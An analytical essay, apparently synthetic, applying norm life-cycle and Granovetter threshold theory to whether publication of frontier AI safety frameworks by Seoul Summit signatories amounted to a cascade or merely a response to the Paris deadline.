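# Tipping points and holdouts in the adoption of frontier AI safety frameworks

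## Safety frameworks, the Seoul promise and the life cycle of a norm

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety framework, or safety framework, is a published document in which a developer of such models says how it will assess severe risks from them, at what thresholds it will act, and what it will then do. OpenAI had one in 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

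According to a theory in political science, a new standard of behaviour, such as adopting a safety framework, spreads slowly at first, through persuasion, and then much faster once enough actors have accepted it, because those actors put pressure on the rest.

### What a safety framework contains

Under most frameworks, the developer evaluates its model and compares the results with capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It defines a capability threshold as a description of something a model could do that would pose a severe risk and call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. All twelve frameworks also cover accountability inside the company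 and how the company will update the document, and nine cover how often it will repeat its evaluations.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical, and links each to a response. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

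OpenAI first applied the upper level, Critical, on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, though the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to judge how much is enough. The thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

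### What the signatories promised

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, six months after Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under outcomes for risk management, accountability and transparency. Paragraphs II to IV contain the substance.

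Under paragraph II, each signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitors how close its models come to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. A signatory may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

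Paragraph III covers mitigations, the measures that keep a risk within its threshold, such as changing a model's behaviour and securing unreleased weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). Paragraph IV covers a model whose risk reaches a threshold anyway. The signatory may continue to develop and deploy it only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

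The pledge is strong on paper, but each company sets its own risk threshold, decides how to test for a breach and judges whether its safeguards suffice. Outside evaluators and governments contribute only "as appropriate".

When developers test their models also matters, especially if they let anyone download the weights. One signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, reaffirmed at the summit that it would open-source its language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot recall weights once they are released, and users can remove safeguards more easily than on a closed model. A threshold is therefore of little use to open-weight developers unless they test the model before release.

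The signatories promised to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, known here as the Paris deadline. This is the only promise in the text with a date, and the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether a company has published a document by then. It is harder to see what the company does with the document. Signatories also promised to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit to society of releasing it. They should still share such details with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

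The Seoul commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for a company that breaks them and no named body to verify compliance. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary from the same week, noted that some observers had criticised this. It replied that voluntary commitments have long been used to govern new technologies, and that this set was unusual in drawing companies from both China and the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the developer xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

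The text also states that signatories' approaches "may evolve" with the science, provided they explain the changes in public. In 2026 Anthropic made a large change to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company dropped this commitment but kept its existing mitigations. Anthropic argued that some of its earlier promises made sense only if other companies matched them, since it might otherwise fall behind. It is debatable whether a signatory can drop its own commitment to pause and still honour paragraph IV, and no one has the authority to decide.

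The scope of the commitments leaves another loophole. They cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could use that definition as an excuse to publish nothing.

### The twenty signatories

The UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the first sixteen companies. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, British officials added more organisations to the official list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The official web page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later change in June 2026, so there are twenty signatories.

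| Based in | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The original sixteen signatories had almost nine months to write a framework, while the four late ones joined only days before the deadline. The late signatories raised the number of Chinese companies on the list from one to three. The UK government described the first sixteen as the most significant AI technology companies in the world, but the list still omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, which by 2025 had both released models that performed comparably to leading closed ones.

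### The life cycle of a norm

The theory of how such a practice spreads comes from international relations. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because the standard concerns what is appropriate, others disapprove of an actor that breaks it, whereas they do not blame an actor for stopping a practice that many share merely because it suits them.

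Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that a new standard is right. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical personnel and supplies as spoils of war.

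If the entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, the norm cascade, begins. States that have accepted the norm press the others to follow through praise and censure, sometimes backed by material sanctions or rewards. The remaining states give way because they want to appear legitimate, to belong to the group, or to be well thought of. Organisations also help spread the norm. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations to shame the violators.

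In the last stage, internalization, actors follow the norm almost automatically and stop debating it. For example, few people today discuss whether medical personnel should have immunity in war.

Many norms fail before they reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this point rarely comes until about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also depends on whether the states that matter most to the norm's purpose are among them. They add that in most cases an emerging norm must first become part of specific international rules or organisations. Written rules define the norm and what counts as a violation, and they give its supporters a procedure for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. The Seoul commitments defined the norm for safety frameworks by describing what a framework should contain and setting a deadline, but they provided no procedure for responding to a company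 that missed it.

### From states to companies

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, but their theory is easier to apply to AI companies than that suggests, because it drew on research into norms within countries from the start. They took the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote about domestic social norms. They also acknowledged that activists sometimes bypass governments and press companies directly, as environmentalists did in their campaign against McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers.

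Later writers applied the stages to business. Segerlund's *Making corporate social responsibility a global concern* traces the idea that companies have social duties from its emergence in the 1970s to a cascade in the 1990s, when activists targeted Nike. Companies can also promote norms themselves, and Hurel and Lobato's *Unpacking Cyber Norms* studies private firms as norm entrepreneurs in cybersecurity.

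Corporate tax shows in more detail how pressure on companies works. In *Is responsible tax behaviour the next frontier of CSR*, an essay from the tax research centre ICTD, the norm entrepreneurs are charities such as Oxfam and Christian Aid, which campaigned to make legal tax avoidance seem morally wrong. Starbucks, facing a boycott in Britain, volunteered to pay the Treasury £20 million without admitting guilt. The energy supplier SSE won praise as the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to earn a certificate for fair tax conduct. Yet the essay expresses doubt that the norm would ever become second nature. Many opponents thought governments should enforce payment through legislation rather than leave companies to decide what amount was ethical.

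The main difference between companies and countries is that a government can order a company to publish a safety framework, whereas no legislature can order a country to adopt a norm. American states have begun to pass such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on rules that centre on implementing and publishing frameworks. Its examples include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Companies also face a competitive pressure that countries may not. A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a country that gives women the vote loses nothing to a neighbour that refuses. Publishing a document costs far less than holding back a model, so companies may readily accept the first and resist the second.

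These differences affect what one can infer from a count of frameworks. An adopter is a developer that has published a safety framework, whatever its quality. A holdout is a developer of advanced models that has not published one, whether or not it promised to. The number of adopters may have grown because early adopters put pressure on later ones, as cascade theory predicts. But sixteen companies that accept the same deadline may all publish at about the same time without influencing one another, and a law can have the same effect. The question is therefore whether enough developers, and the right ones, adopted frameworks for the norm to keep spreading without a shared deadline or a law.

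## How a tipping point works and how one would be recognised

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as tentative hypotheses, that a norm reaches a tipping point when about a third of states have adopted it and these include some critical states. A state is critical if its absence would compromise the norm's purpose, so which states are critical depends on the issue. Britain and France, for example, produced land mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped bring in many other states later that year. A country that neither made nor used mines would not have been critical.

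Moral standing can also make a state critical. South Africa's support for the land-mine ban, under Nelson Mandela, influenced other governments, especially in Africa. But a norm can spread without every critical state, as this one did even though the United States refused to sign the treaty. In AI, a developer is critical if its failure to adopt a safety framework would compromise the norm's purpose, which is to control severe risks from the most capable models.

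### The cases behind the one-third figure

Finnemore and Sikkink count the early stage of women's suffrage from 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls meeting on women's rights in the United States. By 1930, twenty countries had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed at the time. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The average rate therefore rose tenfold, from 0.24 adoptions a year to 2.4.

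The reasons for adoption also changed. Before 1930, every country that adopted women's suffrage did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. After 1930, countries adopted it even where no such pressure existed. This change is better evidence of a tipping point than the higher rate, which depends partly on when the count starts. If it starts in 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections, the early rate is 0.54 a year and the increase is between fourfold and fivefold.

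The number of states also grew. If twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty then, but about sixty-eight had adopted women's suffrage by 1950. Several of the later adopters must therefore have been new states that had never refused women the vote. France, Italy and Japan all gave women the vote in 1944 or 1945, during the shared upheaval around the end of the Second World War.

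The land-mine case moved much faster. By May 1997 sixty states supported a ban, again about a third of the total. The Ottawa treaty only opened for signature that December, so Finnemore and Sikkink are mistaken when they write that 124 states ratified it that month. UNODA's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, lists 122 signatures in Ottawa and 133 in total. A state that signs declares its intention to join, but it is bound only once it ratifies, which generally requires a vote in parliament.

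Ratification took longer. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* lists only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius as having ratified at the time of the conference. The treaty needed forty ratifications to come into force, and did so on 1 March 1999, about six months after the fortieth. By February 2004 it had 141 parties, according to Congressional Digest's *The Ottawa Convention* (2004).

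Support for the ban still roughly doubled in seven months, but this support was a promise, and binding acceptance followed over several years. There is a similar gap between signing the Seoul commitments and publishing a framework.

The signing conference also gave governments a common date, only 14 months after Canada first called for a treaty. That explains why so many signed in the same week, but does less to explain why they supported a ban. According to a history from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017), support grew from about fifty governments to over a hundred before states adopted the treaty text in September 1997.

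### How thresholds carry or stop the spread

Both cases show adoption speeding up, but neither explains why it speeds up at one level of adoption and not another. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives a mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He considers choices between two options, where the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many other people choose it. His main example is joining a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one person as more people join.

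Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must already have joined before that person will. The threshold is zero for an instigator, who would riot even alone, and 100 per cent for someone who would never join.

Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current share joins at the next step, so:

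r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

For example, if 60 per cent have joined, the share at the next step will equal the share of people with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. The process stops when r = F(r), because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. He then replaces the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but no one else joins. Newspapers would describe a radical crowd in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is therefore risky to infer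 what people want from what the group does.

The same thing can happen with a more realistic spread of thresholds. In another of his examples, thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 people. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot never grows much beyond six people. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins, even though the average threshold is still 25.

People may also pay more attention to some members of the group than to others. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100. If 48 people are rioting, this person would normally stay out. But if 20 people in the crowd are the person's friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

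"Critical" has two meanings here. South Africa was critical because its moral standing gave its decision extra weight with other governments, as a friend's decision would have in a crowd. A landmine producer is critical because the ban achieves less without it, whether or not its decision influences anyone else. Likewise, a developer could matter a great deal to AI safety but have little effect on what its rivals publish.

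### An example with twenty firms

Suppose twenty firms are each deciding whether to publish a safety framework. A firm's threshold is the number of other firms that must have published before it will publish. Seven firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Five firms have a threshold of 7, six have a threshold of 10, and two will never publish.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
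|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that have published | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| The same, if one firm is more cautious | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first version, one firm publishes in each round until there are seven. The five firms with a threshold of 7 then publish together, and the six with a threshold of 10 follow, so the spread ends at eighteen. In the second version, the firm whose threshold was 6 now needs to see seven others publish first. No firm will publish seventh, so the count stays at six, and twelve firms that would have published if enough others had never do.

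Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for adoption to reach the whole group. For every number of adopters L, from zero to one less than the group's size, more than L members must have a threshold of L or lower. The cautious version fails this condition at six adopters, because exactly six firms have thresholds of six or lower. The first version fails it only at eighteen, because two firms will never publish. A real cascade can therefore leave holdouts. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* allows for this by dividing people into certain and potential actors, so the spread can stop after reaching only part of the population.

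Suppose that, in the cautious version, a government orders one of the waiting firms with a threshold of 7 to publish. It becomes the seventh adopter, so the other five firms with that threshold follow, and then the six with a threshold of 10. A law can therefore start a cascade as well as take the place of one, since the order to one firm leads eleven others to publish without being ordered to.

A deadline can also produce the first row of the table without any influence between firms. Suppose each firm ignores the others, but eighteen of them intend to keep a promise to publish by the end of round nine. Seven finish early, one at a time, and eleven finish in the last two rounds, which gives the same counts as the cascade. To tell the two apart, one would need to know why the firms published, or what happened among firms that had no deadline.

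Real firms follow their thresholds less strictly than the firms in the model. A chief executive might publish early on a whim, or delay after the firm's threshold has been reached. Macy and Evtushenko added small random deviations of this kind to the model and found that they made the group's behaviour more predictable, because one unexpected adoption can keep the spread going where a gap in the thresholds would otherwise stop it. The effect was weaker in smaller groups, so it is less reliable among twenty firms.

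### Experiments on tipping

The critical mass is the smallest minority that can change a group's behaviour. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent. Researchers cannot easily settle the matter by observing real societies, because they cannot control the size of the minority.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, did this in an online game. They recruited 194 people and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired participants anonymously and at random, showed each pair a photograph of a face and asked both people to type a name for it. Each earned ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name.

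At that point, the researchers' confederates in each group began typing a different name and kept using it. The researchers ran five pairs of groups. Both groups in a pair were the same size, but confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one and at least 25 per cent of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name in the final round. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it, and with a minority of 31 per cent everyone did. In one pair, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

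Centola and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each person uses the name they have seen most often in recent rounds. A few chance meetings with confederates can lead someone to switch, and every switch makes the next more likely. When people in the model remembered twelve rounds, the tipping point was about 24 per cent. It rose to 40 per cent when they remembered 100 rounds, and fell below 10 per cent when they liked the new name twice as much as the old one. The researchers therefore warn against treating 25 per cent as universal.

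Other work supports the warning. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes a tipping point of 20 to 30 per cent as typical, but sensitive to how people are connected and how they think. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) cites observations that much smaller groups may be enough. Pollock, writing about the 2018 experiment in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, reports James Özden's view that campaigners have read far too much into it. Özden objects that participants had no attachment to a name for a stranger's face and earned money by agreeing. He cites tipping points of 50 to 65 per cent even for a habit as minor as using a reusable cup.

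The experiment also differs from the situation of AI developers in two ways. First, its participants could not recognise one another, whereas developers know which of their rivals have published. No participant could have more influence because of who they were. The experiment can therefore test whether the number of adopters matters, but not Finnemore and Sikkink's second hypothesis, that some adopters are critical. Second, players in the naming game could not profit from another player's restraint, whereas a developer can profit when a rival holds back a model. The comparison therefore works better for publishing a framework than for holding back a model.

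The 25 per cent figure also differs from the one-third figure because it is the share of people who will never give up the new behaviour, while one-third is the share of states that have adopted it, however firmly. An early adopter that would weaken its framework if rivals did not match it counts towards the one-third figure but not towards a committed minority.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether a threshold model could predict tipping. In their laboratory societies, participants' preferences gradually changed, and each participant weighed the benefit of departing from the established norm against the penalty for behaving differently from everyone else. The model was accurate in 96 per cent of the societies. When participants chose the penalty, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived.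 Those who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

Policies that helped people reach a common understanding of the benefits of change made them more likely to abandon a harmful norm, according to the abstract of the published article, reproduced by The Living Library. A group may therefore be ready for a new norm long before anyone can tell. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by the same economists, notes that it is hard to know whether a norm still reflects what people think. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that a minority of 24 per cent sees little effect from its efforts and has no way of knowing how close it is to the tipping point.

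These results support the idea that a small change in numbers can have a large and sometimes predictable effect. But researchers control the payoffs in a laboratory, and no one has a list of AI developers' thresholds. Percentages are also a crude measure with so few firms. In a group of twenty, each member is 5 per cent of the total, so a minority can be 20 or 25 per cent but nothing in between.

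### Where the one-third rule is weak

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where, when or how it will happen. The one-third figure is a pattern they noticed in past cases. Since any norm that becomes nearly universal must pass one-third, successful norms alone cannot show that this level is special. One would also need to know how many norms reached one-third and then stopped spreading.

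They note that the temperance campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point, even though many of the people who worked on it also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. They suggest that the norm's content may explain this, because norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, or that promise legal equality, seem to spread more easily between cultures. If so, a norm's content may affect its chances as much as the number of early adopters does.

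The date of a tipping point can also depend on the measure. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that, where a norm takes the form of a treaty, its entry into force may be a useful sign that enough states have accepted it. The land-mine treaty came into force in March 1999, so by this measure the tipping point came almost two years after the surge in support that they date from May 1997, rather than before it.

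For the twenty Seoul signatories, a one-third threshold would be seven firms, rounded up. It would have been six when there were only sixteen signatories, and would be eight if DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, were included. One or two adopters matter little among 190 states, but among twenty companies they could shift the date of the supposed tipping point by months, so seven is best treated as a rough marker.

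Even a sharp rise after the seventh adopter could come from an outside event that moves many developers at once. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshakes, which suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. The virus gave everyone the same reason to stop at the same time. The article adds that new legislation sometimes triggers a change in norms, but that such laws themselves result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure. So even if a law made companies publish, the norm could have helped bring about that law.

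The hypothesis about critical states has a different problem, which is that the land-mine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions both gained support quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Petrova (2019), who studied both treaties in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them, and not merely in spite of it. In her account, the cascade starts earlier than the literature predicts. Governments join more because they want to be seen as leaders, and campaigners praise them for it, than because they imitate their peers or fear being shamed. Her emphasis on leadership suggests that great-power opposition could help by giving smaller states a chance to lead.

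The absent powers still matter, even on her argument. The United States, Russia and China have all manufactured land mines, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia entry *Ottawa Treaty*. They were critical by the test of whether the norm's purpose suffers without them, and they remained free to produce and use mines. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which had joined, began to withdraw in 2025. A norm can spread quickly without including the actors that matter most to its purpose. This would be a greater problem in AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models.

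### Signs of a real cascade

Given these weaknesses, the number of published frameworks cannot settle whether adoption tipped. Four signs taken together would be more convincing.

Adoption should speed up after the threshold, which for the twenty signatories is at about the seventh framework. An increase that coincides with the Paris deadline or a new law is weak evidence of a tipping point, so the most useful period to examine is one in which developers faced neither. Even then, only thirteen signatories would remain, and two or three publications in the same month could be a coincidence. Petrova's work suggests that a rush before a third have adopted would not rule out a cascade.

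After a tipping point, firms can be expected to begin adopting safety frameworks even without internal advocates. In the case of women's suffrage, a country's internal advocates were its national women's movement. In an AI company, they would be founders, safety researchers or other employees who wanted a framework for their own reasons. Where such people exist, their persuasion may be enough to explain adoption. A company without them that publishes a framework after its rivals do is more likely to be responding to those rivals. Outsiders will often find this hard to judge because companies rarely disclose their internal arguments, but they can check whether the company had a safety team or had spoken about severe risks before it published.

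One sign of a tipping point would be adopters and monitors pressing the remaining developers to follow. Developers with frameworks might criticise those without, or make a framework a condition of doing business. Independent organisations might compare companies and publicise the gaps, as the Red Cross did with violations of the Geneva Convention. Praise would also be a sign, if Petrova is right that it drives the early stage. Pressure that comes after a company has published its framework cannot explain why it published, and pressure from a government that is preparing a law may work mainly as a warning of that law.

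One sign of a tipping point would be that holdouts feel obliged to justify themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink use the American position on land mines as an example. The Arms Control Association reported that the American representative at the Ottawa conference said his country could sign the treaty if it found alternatives to the mines in Korea and to an anti-tank system that contained anti-personnel mines. If the United States had not recognised a norm against mines, it would have had no need to explain why it kept them.

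An AI company that signed the Seoul commitments and apologises for a late framework may be acknowledging only that it broke a promise. If a developer that never signed them, and that no law requires to publish a framework, explained why it had none, that would be stronger evidence that it recognises a norm. If such a developer publishes neither a framework nor a reason for not having one, it gives no sign of recognising the norm.

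## Who published a framework, and what the Paris deadline changed

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. Five did so between September 2023 and January 2025, and the other seven in February and March 2025, around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February. Adoption passed one-third of the signatories in the week before the summit deadline and stopped within weeks of it. METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

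### When each developer first published

| Order | Developer | First framework | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| 2 | OpenAI | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Before Seoul |
| 4 | Magic | Between May 2024 and early February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris |
| 5 | Naver | Between May 2024 and early February 2025 | Between Seoul and Paris |
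| 6 | Meta | 3 February 2025 | Weeks around Paris |
| 7 | G42 | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 | Weeks around Paris |
| 8 | Cohere | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 | Weeks around Paris |
| 9 | Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Weeks around Paris |
| 10 | Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Weeks around Paris |
| 11 | xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Weeks around Paris |
| 12 | NVIDIA | By the end of March 2025 | Weeks around Paris |

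The publication dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft come from a March 2026 copy of METR's public list of frameworks, archived as Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. In August 2024 METR also confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit. The month for xAI comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

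Some of the other dates are less certain. METR appears to list companies in order of publication, since every known date fits that order. If so, Magic and Naver published between Google DeepMind and Meta, and G42 and Cohere published between Meta and Microsoft. The file name of Amazon's framework contains the word "final" and what look like the dates 7 and 9 February, so Amazon may have been revising the text until the day before the summit.

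The exact day xAI published its draft is also unclear. METR dates its list 8 February 2025 and includes xAI, but the file name of xAI's draft contains the date 20 February. Either METR added xAI to the list later or xAI replaced an earlier draft, and in both cases xAI published in February.

NVIDIA's date matters more, because an error there would change the shape of the adoption curve. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from soon after the Paris summit lists eleven published frameworks and includes NVIDIA among seven signatories without one. By March 2025, METR was counting NVIDIA as the twelfth adopter. The current version of NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025. Treating that as the date of first publication would wrongly suggest that the norm gained a new adopter half a year after Paris.

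IBM and Samsung also published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but METR lists them separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. Counting both would raise the total to fourteen. The remaining six signatories are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

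### The shape of the curve

| Date | Adopters | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| End of December 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| End of January 2025 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 February 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| End of March 2025 | 12 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 0 |

Until the end of January 2025, another company adopted a safety framework every three to four months on average. Seven more then adopted one in two months, about twelve times the earlier rate. The adoption of women's suffrage sped up less sharply after 1930, but its faster pace lasted for twenty years, compared with less than two months for the frameworks.

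The Seoul promise did little to speed up publication at first. Three companies published frameworks in the nine months before the summit, and only two did in the eight months after it, although thirteen of the sixteen signatories still had to publish one. The rate rose only when the Paris deadline was days away.

G42 was probably the seventh adopter, which took the total past one-third of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. If that had started a cascade, other companies would have noticed that frameworks were becoming normal and decided to write their own. Drafting and approval take time, so most of those frameworks should have appeared later in 2025. Cohere and Microsoft published within days of G42, too soon to have written their frameworks in response. Only Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA followed, all by the end of March, and all three were signatories.

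Publications followed the pattern we would expect from a deadline alone, with a cluster just before the date, perhaps a few late ones, and then no more.

A cascade can also stop early if the remaining companies have high thresholds or would never publish, so the flat line after March 2025 doesn't prove that the companies had no influence on one another. Each signatory knew from May 2024 that fifteen others had made the same promise, and may have published only because it expected them to do so too. In that case the deadline would have worked partly by coordinating companies that cared what their rivals did. Publication dates can't show which companies were influenced in this way and which simply kept their word.

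Magic is the best evidence that something other than the promise led some companies to publish, though it is only one case. The company, which builds AI models for writing code, published its policy before British officials added it to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published before they signed, but they were the first to do so, whereas Magic had three examples to follow. It may have copied them, or its founders may have worried about severe risks anyway.

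Leaving out these four early adopters gives a rough measure of how well the deadline worked. The other sixteen signatories all owed a framework when they signed. Eight of them published one by the end of March 2025, and of those only Naver published before February. This is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, but the other eight failed to publish one by then.

Earlier adopters may have influenced the content of later frameworks more than their timing. In March 2025, METR compared the nine later frameworks with the first three and found many of the same components. Eight of the nine covered the security of model weights, and six set capability thresholds. Fewer included the most restrictive parts. Five gave conditions for halting deployment, and four for halting development.

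This similarity may also come from the Seoul text, which asks for thresholds, mitigations and a process for stopping. Companies that worked from the text could have produced similar documents without reading one another's. But earlier policies and ideas may also have influenced the text. METR had introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both put it into practice before the governments announced the commitments.

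### One-third of which group?

The share of adopters depends on who is in the group, so the table below gives the date when adoption reached one-third for five possible groups. Each adopter counts from the date of its first framework, even if it signed the Seoul commitments later.

| Group | Adopters | Share | One-third mark | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty signatories | 12 | 60% | 7 | 3–8 February 2025 |
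| The original sixteen | 10 | 63% | 6 | 3–8 February 2025 |
| Twenty signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba | 12 | 55% | 8 | 3–8 February 2025 |
| Eleven American signatories | 9 | 82% | 4 | Between Seoul and February 2025 |
| Nine leading developers in 2026 | 5 | 56% | 3 | May 2024 |

The three largest groups reached one-third within a few days of each other because so many companies published in the same week. More generally, any group that includes all twelve adopters and has between sixteen and thirty-six members reached one-third in February or March 2025. A larger group would not have reached it. Among signatories, then, the choice of denominator changes the final share by a few percentage points but hardly affects the date.

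Narrower groups reached the mark earlier. The nine leading developers are those graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Google DeepMind was the third of the nine to publish a framework, in May 2024, shortly before sixteen companies made the Seoul promise.

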